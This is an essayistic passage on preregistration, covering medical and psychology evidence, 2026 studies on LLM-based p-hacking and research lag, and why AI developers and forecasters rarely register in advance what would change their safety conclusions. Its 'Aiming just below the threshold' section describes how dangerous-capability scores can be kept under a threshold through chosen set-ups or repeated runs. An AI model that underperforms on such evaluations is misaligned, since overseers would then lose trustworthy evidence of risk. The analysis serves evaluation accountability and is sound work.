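Medicine has the longest record of what registration achieves. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) found a significant benefit on their primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8 percent) published in 2000 or later. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had registered on ClinicalTrials.gov before publication.

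One explanation is that registration stopped researchers from choosing whichever outcome came out best. Some of the evidence fits this well. Twelve of the 25 later trials had a significant positive result on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If researchers had been free to present that measure as the main one, nearly half of these trials could have reported a success, not far below the earlier rate.

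But Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that this before-and-after comparison can't isolate the cause. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved by 2000, which left less for a new treatment to add, and the NHLBI had become more closely involved in running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin found little support for another explanation, that later trials compared new treatments with tougher alternatives, since about 60 percent of trials in both periods used a placebo.

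The dates in their tables also weaken the case for registration as the cause. Funding for 18 of the 25 later trials began before 2000, and ClinicalTrials.gov opened only in February of that year. Researchers must have registered those trials some time after planning them, and researchers on two of the trials published their main results in 2000. Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if it was in the registry before publication, a much weaker standard than registration before the first patient enrols. The fall from 57 to 8 percent is too large to put down to chance, but their data can't show how much of it registration caused.

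Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked in *COMPare* whether researchers report what they registered. For all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015, they compared the article with a protocol or registry entry from before the trial began. All five journals endorsed guidelines that tell authors to report every planned outcome and declare any change. The articles correctly reported 76 percent of the planned primary outcomes and 55 percent of the secondary ones. They also included 365 undeclared new outcomes, more than five per trial.

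Goldacre and colleagues counted a change as correct if the authors declared it, whatever their reason. They applied the same standard to themselves, declaring two outcomes they added to their own study at the end. Their figures therefore measure undeclared changes, whether or not anyone meant to hide them.

They then tested whether the journals would correct the record. Of the 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies that called for a correction letter, and the team sent one for each. The journals published 23 of these letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected every letter, while *The Lancet* printed 16 of 20 after an average wait of 150 days. One journal replied that it used its own judgement about which outcomes to report. Another suggested that switching outcomes was acceptable if it didn't affect the main results.

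COMPare had no group of unregistered trials, so it can't show whether registration reduces switching. But without registered outcomes, Goldacre and colleagues would have had much less to check the articles against. Checking took them one to seven hours per trial. An entry with one threshold and one measurement source should take far less time. The journals' response is a reason to assign the check to someone who won't be embarrassed by the result.

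### Psychology

The evidence from psychology is also encouraging but hard to interpret. Vaccaro (2026) writes in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that, in early studies, preregistered research tended to report smaller effects and more null results than other research. In the strictest form of preregistration, the registered report, a journal reviews the plan and provisionally accepts the article before the authors have any results, so a null result can't prevent publication.

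These studies compare preregistered with ordinary research, but researchers usually choose which kind to do. Those who preregister may be more careful anyway, or may save preregistration for hypotheses they think are long shots. We would expect more null results in preregistered studies if preregistration prevents false positives, but also if it attracts riskier ideas.

Hofman and colleagues saw how deviations can begin when they watched six doctoral students in machine learning use their preregistration form. The students had to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers and test their final model only once, on data they had not used to build it. Asked what they would do if the model did worse than expected on those data, three of the six described adjusting it and testing it again on the same data, which would make the reported accuracy misleadingly high unless they disclosed the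 retest. They had just filled in a form meant to prevent this, and two of the three had said they saw benefits in preregistration. Six students are too few to estimate how common this is, but their answers suggest that some people deviate because they don't understand why the rule exists.

### Two AI studies from 2026

Researchers who use a language model to label their data can reword the prompt or change the settings until the labels support the conclusion they want. This is a form of p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. An ordinary preregistration offers little protection, since researchers can try everything on the model before registering. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes registering the whole procedure and then running it on the first suitable model released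 afterwards, because nobody can tune a prompt to a model that isn't available yet.

The researchers tested the idea on two questions with known answers. The first was how many of 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, which should be none. The second was which day had fewer calories in each of 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days. Nobody had been put on a diet between the two days, so the second day should be lower about half the time. The researchers wrote eleven combinations of prompts and settings, and counted one as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3 percent of the reviews as AI-written or picked the second day in at least 53 percent of the pairs.

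All this was registered on 25 March 2026, six days before the first eligible model, xAI's Grok 4.20, came out. Five more that appeared by the end of May were also tested. Seven hacks had worked on the previous model, OpenAI's GPT 5.4, and six of them failed on Grok 4.20. Across all 20 models in the study, 74 percent of the hacks in the review task and 73 percent in the diary task failed on the next model. But 14 of those models came out before the registration, so the main registered evidence is the seven cases on Grok 4.20.

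The test also deviated from the registration. OpenAI had released GPT 5.4 shortly before the registration, which did not list it among the models already tested. Thomas and colleagues disclose this in a footnote and say it does not affect the registered test, although the figure of six out of seven uses GPT 5.4 as its baseline. The change doesn't seem to have made the result look better. With the previous model, GPT 5.3 Chat, as the baseline, their data show five hacks, none of which worked on Grok 4.20.

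The threshold for the diaries is a bigger weakness. A model guessing at random would have about a 31 percent chance of picking the second day at least 53 times in 100. In the published results, 44 of 184 usable diary tests reached the threshold, so a combination chosen blindly would fall short on a given model about 76 percent of the time. The hacks fell short on the next model almost as often, 73 percent of the time. Success on one model was therefore almost no help in predicting success on the next, and many of the hacks may have been luck. The protocol still protects readers, because luck seldom repeats, but a fresh set of diaries might have protected them nearly as well.

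The analyst's entry has a similar safeguard, since most of the models that METR will measure in 2027 don't exist when she registers it.

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) used preregistration in a much larger project, which measured how far academic studies of AI lag behind the best models available. It compared the language models tested in 18,574 articles on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The median article tested a model 10.45 points below the best one available at the time, about 1.3 times the gap between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which came out nine months apart in 2025.

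They registered the plan on the Open Science Framework and published a long list of deviations, including these:

- They had planned to use an OpenAI model to extract information from the articles, but switched to a DeepSeek model that cost about 7 percent as much per token.
- The plan told them to stop if two human coders agreed too little about which model an article mainly tested. Their first check gave an agreement score of 0.896, above the minimum of 0.80, so they carried on. The score they now report is 0.681.
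- An AI model, directed by one of the two coders, settled the coders' disagreements. The plan had called for an independent third reviewer.
- They did not report several of the planned analyses.

For the third deviation, readers can see how much the coders' judgements affect the result. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5 percent of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the model tested. The estimate would be 50.2 percent using only one coder's labels and 58.6 percent using only the other's. But they supply their register of smaller deviations only on request, so most readers will never check it.

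They also admit that two of their registered tests could hardly have failed. The first checked whether the typical gap was greater than zero. No model can score above the best one available, so the gap is never negative, and any article that used a weaker model counted towards a positive result. The second included only models whose company also had a better one, which guaranteed a positive gap.

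The size of the gap is more informative, but it depends heavily on an assumption. Most articles don't say when the tests took place, so the plan assumed a date 180 days before publication. With no delay the median gap would be 14.84 points, and with a delay of a year it would be 3.83. Among the 746 articles that state the test date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap is 3.52 points. Registering the 180 days in advance stopped the researchers from choosing the most striking figure afterwards, but the assumption could still be wrong.

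An analyst writing a warning entry can make the same mistake by choosing a threshold that is almost certain to be met. Her possible updates, weighted by their probabilities, must average out to zero, so a hit she already expected can raise her estimate only slightly. If she starts at 30 percent and gives a hit a 95 percent chance, a hit can't justify moving her above 32 percent (0.30 / 0.95), however impressive it looks.

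### How authors can abuse an entry

Authors can register an entry and still mislead their readers. Some signs are visible from outside:

| Abuse | Sign |
|---|---|
| Registering after a private look | The result appears soon after registration and only just passes the threshold, and the author had access to unpublished results |
| Vague wording | Readers who have the entry and the result still disagree about whether the threshold was met |
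| Many entries, one reported | The author mentions the entry only once it has come true, and has no public list of the others |
| Silent edits | The text differs from an archived copy or no longer matches its code |
| Explaining away a miss | The author accepts welcome results in full but finds fault with the test after unwelcome ones |

A private look is the hardest of these to prove. A researcher can try many designs, find one that works and register only that one. On the registration form that Vaccaro proposes, researchers therefore report how many versions of the prompt they tried, which models they used, and whether early results shaped their hypotheses. Someone who tried fifteen prompts before choosing one has done nothing wrong, but readers should trust the result less than if it came from the first prompt. A dishonest researcher can lie on the form, but the lie is then on record and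 others may find evidence against it. For a warning indicator, the analyst's entry similarly records whether the author has seen any unpublished results.

An author can check for vague wording before registering by giving the draft to two people with a few invented results, including awkward ones, and asking each to declare the threshold met, not met or void. If they disagree, she can still fix the entry. This exercise might well have exposed the missing date in the analyst's rule about new tasks.

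Registries offer some protection against multiple entries. According to Thomas and colleagues, AsPredicted flags and blocks submissions that are nearly identical, and the Open Science Framework makes hidden registrations public after an embargo. Neither measure would stop someone who spread their entries across several sites.

Explaining away is hard to identify from one case, because a test can turn out to be bad, but it is easier to see across several entries. Suppose an author departs from her intended update five times, and each time ends up closer to what she believed at the start. If departures in either direction were equally likely and independent, all five would go the same way only about 6 percent of the time. Readers should watch for this in sceptics as well as in people worried about AI, since a hit is the unwelcome result for a sceptic.

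### Objections to the method

Szollosi and colleagues, a group of psychologists, object that registration can't fix a weak theory. The analyst, for example, thinks long time horizons are a sign that AI will soon take over research. If that reasoning is poor, she can register the entry flawlessly, apply every rule honestly and still finish with a worse estimate than she started with.

The objection is right about the limits of registration, but registration can still expose a theory's weak points early. A colleague who thinks the analyst's 15 percent for a hit is far too low can tell her so a year before the result. If she can't defend any figure, that suggests her theory doesn't predict much. If someone gives her a better argument halfway through the year, she should change her estimate and log the change, because the entry is meant to make her account for her reasons and shouldn't stop her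 from improving them.

Another objection, which Vaccaro quotes from Horton and colleagues (2023), is that preregistration has little benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. They think it suits traditional experiments, whose high fixed costs already discourage researchers from repeating them until they get the answer they want.

Vaccaro replies that low cost is the reason to register, because it lets researchers run many versions of an experiment and choose which result to report. She tested whether language models show anchoring, a human tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate. She ran 2,430 versions of the experiment, varying the model, prompt, question and other details. Some versions showed strong anchoring, some showed none, and some showed the opposite effect. A researcher could have published any of these results, and could even have picked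 three models that agreed and presented them as a robustness check. Vaccaro also points out that preregistering meta-analyses, which pool the results of existing studies, is now widely accepted even though they cost almost nothing to rerun.

Published code only reproduces the version of an experiment that the researchers chose to report, and reviewers rarely have time to try the alternatives. Publishing the code is therefore not enough, although some machine-learning researchers think it is when an experiment is cheap enough for readers to rerun. Waiting for better models isn't enough either. Four of the six models that Thomas and colleagues tested after registering could still be hacked by at least one of the eleven combinations.

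The objection applies more to a laboratory that runs its own sabotage test than to the analyst, who can't rerun METR's tests until she likes the answer. The laboratory's staff could try many prompts in an afternoon and publish the score that suited them. Vaccaro suggests taking advantage of how easy the test is to rerun by registering a whole set of versions. The laboratory could register fifty prompts and a rule for combining the scores, such as taking the median or the worst, and then report all fifty.

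## Why forecasters and laboratories rarely do it

A laboratory that registered fifty prompts and a rule for combining the scores would be very unusual. AI developers publish long documents about their safety tests, but they hardly ever record beforehand which results would change their conclusions. People who forecast AI progress seldom do so either.

### What a developer could write

When a company releases an AI model, it usually publishes a model report, or system card, that describes its safety tests. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for the parts of these reports that cover chemical and biological weapons. They wrote its 28 criteria after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies.

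Under one criterion, on falsification, a developer gets half a point for stating what evidence would have significantly changed its conclusion about the model's risk. For a full point, it must also state whether it registered these conditions beforehand, in public or with a credible third party. Read literally, this gives a full point to a developer that admits it registered nothing, but McCaslin and colleagues make clear that they want registration to become standard practice. They allow a developer to change its interpretation later if it acknowledges the change.

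Their model answer comes from an invented company. On 15 December 2024, before testing, it told the British and American governments' AI institutes that it would move its model up to "Elevated Concern" if at least three of these five conditions held:

- The model beats the average human expert on two or more tests.
- It raises beginners' success rate by at least 30 percentage points.
- Testers who attack its safeguards get past them at least 40 percent of the time.
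- The company finds a "major" increase in threat in at least four internal scenarios.
- More than half of a panel of experts think the model needs the next level of safeguards.

The invented company finishes testing on 23 December, discusses the results for two weeks in January and releases the model on 25 January. Anyone with its letter of 15 December could check whether the company followed the rule.

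They could also criticize the rule in advance. All five conditions count equally, yet elsewhere in the example the company calls its study of beginners the primary evidence and gives the written tests much less weight. Under the rule, a model could double or triple beginners' success, beat the experts on every test and still stay at the lower level. A reviewer at either institute could have pointed this out in December, before anyone had a result to defend. The rule also doesn't include an intended update, because it sets a risk category rather than a probability.

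Under another criterion, the developer should forecast how the model's performance might improve over the next three to six months and, for a full point, when a model in the same family might reach an important threshold. McCaslin and colleagues credit OpenAI and Anthropic with already estimating how long their models would stay below such a threshold.

### The model reports of 2025

Reed and colleagues, who had all worked on the standard, used it in October 2025 to grade the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one report fully or partly met 16 of the 23 criteria they counted. No report gave concrete conditions that would have falsified its conclusion.

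OpenAI and Anthropic had come close. OpenAI used "indicative thresholds" internally to flag a model that might have reached a dangerous level, and Anthropic published a threshold for each test. But Anthropic did not explain how it would combine the results, so a reader who learned that a model had passed three of six thresholds could not work out what the company should conclude.

Three reports are a small sample, and they came out before the standard, so no company was ignoring a request it had seen. But Reed and colleagues chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available. Some other companies had published no report on their leading model, or too little to grade.

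Some developers have no thresholds to preregister. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one company's safety policy 0 percent on defining its risk indicators numerically. The policy names public tests, such as TruthfulQA, which tests for false statements, but sets no score at which the company would become concerned.

### Anthropic's system cards in 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, has more numbers to hold the company to. (The two are the same model with different safeguards.) For each automated biology test, Anthropic gives a "benchmark of notable capability":

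| Test | Benchmark | Result for Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Experts' average of 0.221 | 0.58 |
| Evading checks on DNA orders | All ten pathogens by at least one method | One of ten |
| Designing RNA sequences | Better than three-quarters of 57 skilled people | Passed |
| Predicting which virus shells will assemble | Better than a specialised protein model | Passed |

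The last two tests concern a threshold that Anthropic calls CB-2, which a model crosses if it can replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. Mythos 5.1 passed both tests, but Anthropic concluded that it had not crossed CB-2. Anthropic describes the tests as necessary but insufficient, meaning that a low score could have ruled out the danger but no score could have established it.

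The decision therefore depended on human judgement. Experts in biology and chemistry tried to plan attacks with the model's help and rated that help from 0 to 4, where 4 means insight comparable to a world-leading expert's. The biologists' median rating was 2, and Anthropic notes that no expert has yet given any model a 4. It does not say how many ratings of 4 would have changed its decision.

Anthropic also lists four weaknesses that it considers disqualifying. It had already cited two of them, a lack of original ideas and poor strategic judgement, against the earlier Mythos 5. Readers therefore knew before September that progress on those two would count, which is a rough public falsifying condition. The other two emerged from testing Mythos 5.1, which sometimes misrepresents published findings and judges technical detail badly. These are reasonable objections to calling a model a world-class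 specialist. But if the model had overcome the first two, Anthropic could still have cited the new ones to reach the same conclusion.

In one test, a version of Mythos 5.1 trained without the usual refusals ran simulated influence campaigns and scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appears saturated and measures persuasion of simulated people. The analyst's entry also covers saturated tests, but she wrote before the result that saturation would make her more worried.

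The closest thing to a registered threshold concerns AI research. Anthropic would consider its threshold crossed if AI caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's own AI progress, the same test it had used for Mythos 5. It found no such doubling, but it removed many of the underlying measures from the public version of its risk report. METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up is so close to 2 that the result could depend on which measure is used, over how many months, and how much of the speed-up AI must have caused.

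Anthropic has moved away from fixed thresholds over the year, partly because its models kept exceeding them. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critical forum post about the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, reports that the model achieved a 427-fold speed-up on one task. The threshold was 100-fold, and Anthropic equated a 300-fold speed-up with about 40 hours of expert work. Anthropic then relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that the model remained below the next level of autonomy. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the April system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's new policy puts less emphasis on tests that rule a capability in or out and more on an overall assessment.

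### Two predictions that OpenAI made in advance

OpenAI has twice fixed something beforehand. In its GPT-4 technical report of March 2023, it described predicting the model's score on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, before training had finished. It used results from much smaller models, some trained with a thousandth of the computing power, and fitted this formula:

−average of log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

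Here C is the computing power used in training, and α and k are constants estimated from the small models. Suppose a small model typically solves a problem in 10 percent of attempts, so the left side is 2.30. Suppose also that each tenfold increase in computing power multiplies the left side by 0.6. After three such increases it is 0.50, which corresponds to a pass rate of about 61 percent.

OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Its report charts the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. According to the report, the predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. OpenAI planned to register predictions for more capabilities before training future models, and hoped others would do the same. Nearly four years later, neither OpenAI nor its competitors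 seem to do this regularly.

The other prediction was a goal that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced in October 2025. The company aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, though he warned that it might fail completely to meet these goals. In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had built the intern, which it defined as a system that carries out, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

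| | GPT-4's coding score | The research intern |
|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI fixed beforehand | A predicted pass rate for each group of problems | A job title and a month |
| When the public learned of it | With the result | Eleven months before the result |
| What it settled afterwards | Which group to show in the chart | How to measure whether it had an intern |
| Who measured the result | OpenAI | OpenAI |
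| Intended update | None | None |

The intern goal had a firm deadline, but Altman's announcement named no test or score, so OpenAI's figures from 2026 support more than one verdict. Its agents completed 35 percent of the four-to-eight-hour tasks, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in over half of those successes. In October 2025, the goal could naturally be read as finishing most day-long tasks alone, which OpenAI missed, or as giving useful help on longer projects with supervision, which it arguably achieved.

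Both predictions were also about outcomes OpenAI wanted. A company gains from showing it can forecast the results of an expensive training run, and an ambitious goal may attract staff and investors. These cases show that a laboratory can commit to a prediction in advance when it sees a benefit, though two cases from one company can't establish a pattern.

### The laboratories' reasons

No leading AI company seems to have explained publicly why it doesn't register in advance what would show its safety conclusions to be wrong. Evidence supports some of the likely reasons, and the others are guesses.

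McCaslin and colleagues describe testers working under intense time pressure and cite press reports that some had only hours or days to consider their results before a release. This pressure might be what keeps companies from preregistering, but that is a guess, and not a very convincing one, because a company can write the conditions while the model is still in training and reuse most of them for the next model.

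Preregistration can be simple. For *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), researchers locked one file for each set of tests before collecting any data. It contained their predictions, the criteria for passing each stage, the exact prompts and the scripts for judging the answers. Their software stopped a run if the provider returned a model version other than the registered one. They ran only 15 trials per set, five for each of three models, so preregistering a company's whole safety programme would take longer. But a rushed team needs a written rule more, because it has less time to notice that it is reasoning towards the answer its employer would like.

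A company can also object that its thresholds are still under study. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from a service that tracks changes to company documents, describes how Anthropic reworded its CB-2 threshold. The earlier wording focused on help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The new wording requires a model that can replace a world-leading specialist. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model that could help such a team without being able to replace the specialist might have met the old wording and not the new one.

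The tests also change. Anthropic recently updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the old version and Mythos 5 scored 0.56. On the new version, Opus 5 scores 0.55 and Mythos 5 scores 0.59. Anthropic considers these differences too small to matter, but an entry about which model scored higher would have come out differently on each version.

A company whose thresholds are unsettled has good reason to avoid a binding promise, but it can still register a provisional threshold with an expiry date and amend it openly before the next results arrive. If it discovers a fault only after seeing the results, it can change the threshold and record the change as a deviation. Readers could then compare the two wordings, see when the company made the change, and decide whether it was a clarification.

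Reed and colleagues suggest a more serious reason. Developers weigh many kinds of evidence together without an agreed method, so they may justifiably prefer an overall judgement to a fixed rule. Such a judgement is harder to preregister. Reed and colleagues recommend that companies publish an indicative set of results that would signal a substantially higher risk than expected, and remain free to revise that set.

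An intended update leaves even more room for judgement, because it doesn't dictate a decision. Suppose Anthropic had started with a 10 percent probability that Mythos 5.1 would cross CB-2. Suppose it had also put the probability of a median rating of 3 or more from the biologists at 75 percent if the model crossed the threshold and 15 percent if it didn't. A median of 3 or more would then have raised the probability of crossing to 36 percent, and a lower one would have reduced it to 3 percent. The actual median of 2 would have supported Anthropic's conclusion, and readers would have known by how much. Even if the probability had risen to 36 percent, managers could still have considered everything else they knew before deciding. The need for judgement is therefore only a weak argument against registering beliefs, though it is a strong one against automatic rules.

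Secrecy is a documented concern, and the one with the most complete solution. Details of a dangerous test might help someone build a weapon, and internal research measures are valuable to competitors. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give the sensitive parts to a third party, such as a government institute, and publish a statement from it in the model report. Anthropic already shares confidential material with outside reviewers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the material METR received to review the company's February 2026 risk report, including an internal review and some results of monitoring for faster AI research. Anthropic shared this material as evidence for claims it had already made, but it could also share its conditions confidentially before testing. The public would learn less than from an open entry, but much more than it does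 now.

Laboratories may avoid preregistration because they fear legal trouble, which is plausible but remains conjecture. If a company registered that a certain score would mean a 40 percent chance of serious danger, then saw that score and released the model, anyone the model harmed would want to show the entry to a court. Depositing the entry privately might not help, since courts can order people to hand over documents. The company could reduce the risk by wording the entry as an estimate and keeping it separate from the policies it is legally required to follow. The entry could also help the company if it ever had to prove that it had thought carefully, since it would provide some evidence of that. Whether the legal risk outweighs this benefit is a question for lawyers in each country, and the worry will remain until a company tests it.

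The commercial harm from preregistering is also mostly conjecture. A registered forecast can reveal when a company expects its next big advance, and a registered alarm may oblige it to explain an awkward result just as it wants to advertise the model. Sealing the entry keeps the forecast private until the model is released. The company would still have to explain the awkward result, because that is part of the purpose of preregistration. These concerns explain quite well why companies rarely preregister, but outsiders have no reason to accept them as an excuse.

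A simpler explanation may be that few people ask for preregistration. Reuel and colleagues left most commitments made before a test out of the fields on their website, because these commitments are rarely published and longer forms put people off. Their caution is understandable, since the median benchmark on the site has only 10.7 percent of its documentation filled in. But a company that completes every field still won't have stated what would have changed its mind.

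### Aiming just below the threshold

A company that publishes a threshold of 50 percent may make sure its model scores just below it. This worry is partly conjecture, but there are precedents. McCaslin and colleagues note that Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars, and they cite evidence that AI companies have tried several versions of a model to get a better score on a public benchmark. A company could do the same to get a lower score on a test of dangerous capabilities.

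Aiming below the threshold is sometimes harmless or even welcome, as when a company removes dangerous knowledge from a model to lower its score. It becomes a problem when the score falls but the model remains just as dangerous. In an invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, the same model scores 47 percent in the standard set-up, 53 percent with additional software around it, and 64 percent when it also has more time and testers keep the best of five answers. A company with a threshold of 50 percent could stay below it by testing only in the standard set-up.

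A company can also get a low score by chance. Suppose a model's true score is 52 percent and each test result has a standard error of 4 points. A single test will come out below 50 percent about 31 percent of the time. If the company runs three independent tests and reports the lowest, the chance rises to 67 percent.

An entry can close both routes by fixing the set-up and the number of runs, and by naming an outside body to do the measuring. A company can also set a lower threshold that gives earlier warning. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes a developer that watches an "alert threshold" in addition to its main threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The developer could also try to keep its score below the alert threshold, but it would have to hold the score down much further. Keeping the exact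 threshold secret, including from the staff who train the model, would make it harder for people inside the company to aim below it. A government institute could hold a copy.

The worry that companies will manipulate scores has less force when the scores guide beliefs rather than actions. A rule that halts a release at 50 percent gives the company a strong reason to score 49. Someone who registers a belief can let its probability rise gradually, for instance to 35 percent after a score of 45 percent, 40 after a score of 50 and 45 after a score of 55. One point more or less on the score then makes almost no difference, so there is little to gain from manipulating it. Companies also want high scores on many measures. A developer whose model could work alone for 40 hours would probably want its customers to know, so the analyst has little reason to fear that developers will keep the result low.

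### The forecasters' reasons

Individual forecasters have no release dates or trade secrets, and they can register on a free web page. Yet they rarely register in advance how they would update their forecasts. Nobody seems to have surveyed them about why, so their motives are conjecture, although there is evidence of some of the obstacles.

One likely motive is reputation. A commentator who writes that AI "could soon" take over AI research can claim credit if it happens and has nothing to retract if it doesn't. Even a good forecaster who registers exact numbers will sometimes be visibly wrong. Someone who makes ten independent predictions, each with well-calibrated 80 percent confidence, has an 89 percent chance of at least one miss that critics can quote.

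The remedy is to publish all ten forecasts together, so readers can see that about two misses were expected. Public misses are also less damaging than people may fear. Cotra advertised hers in the title of her article, and METR employs her. But people whose careers suffered from a bad forecast may be less visible. A commentator whose readers never ask for numbers also has little to gain by offering them, and that will probably remain true until readers start to discount vague claims.

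Good entries also take a long time to write. FRI's participants narrowed about 250 ideas to four questions that they forecast carefully, and the analyst's long entry still lacked an important date. But most of this work has to be done only once. An institute or a forecasting site could publish the indicator, threshold, window and measurement source, and each forecaster would add only a starting probability and an intended update, as the analyst's colleague did with her sabotage entry. Lack of time is therefore a poor excuse for ignoring an entry that somebody else has already written, though it is a fair one for not writing the first entry on a subject.

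Forecasting sites reward people for how well their probabilities match events, and an intended update is hard to score that way. A site can score the analyst's 63 percent only if a model reaches 40 hours, and even then it must wait until the end of 2030 to find out whether her claim was true.

A site should not score her early by checking whether she moved to 63 percent as she said she would. She may have learned something else in the meantime, and a penalty for changing her plan would push her to report a number she no longer believes. The site could instead show her the planned and actual figures side by side and ask for a sentence about the difference. Site owners could add this easily, but until they do, forecasters who want such a reminder will have to arrange it themselves.

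Finally, two people who disagree may find no indicator that both accept as evidence. FRI's search for shared questions showed that this obstacle is real, but people don't have to agree on an indicator to register their views on it. Someone who thinks a finding would be no evidence can register a likelihood ratio of 1. If the finding then arrives and that person presents it as proof of what they had always believed, anyone can point out that they had registered it as no evidence.
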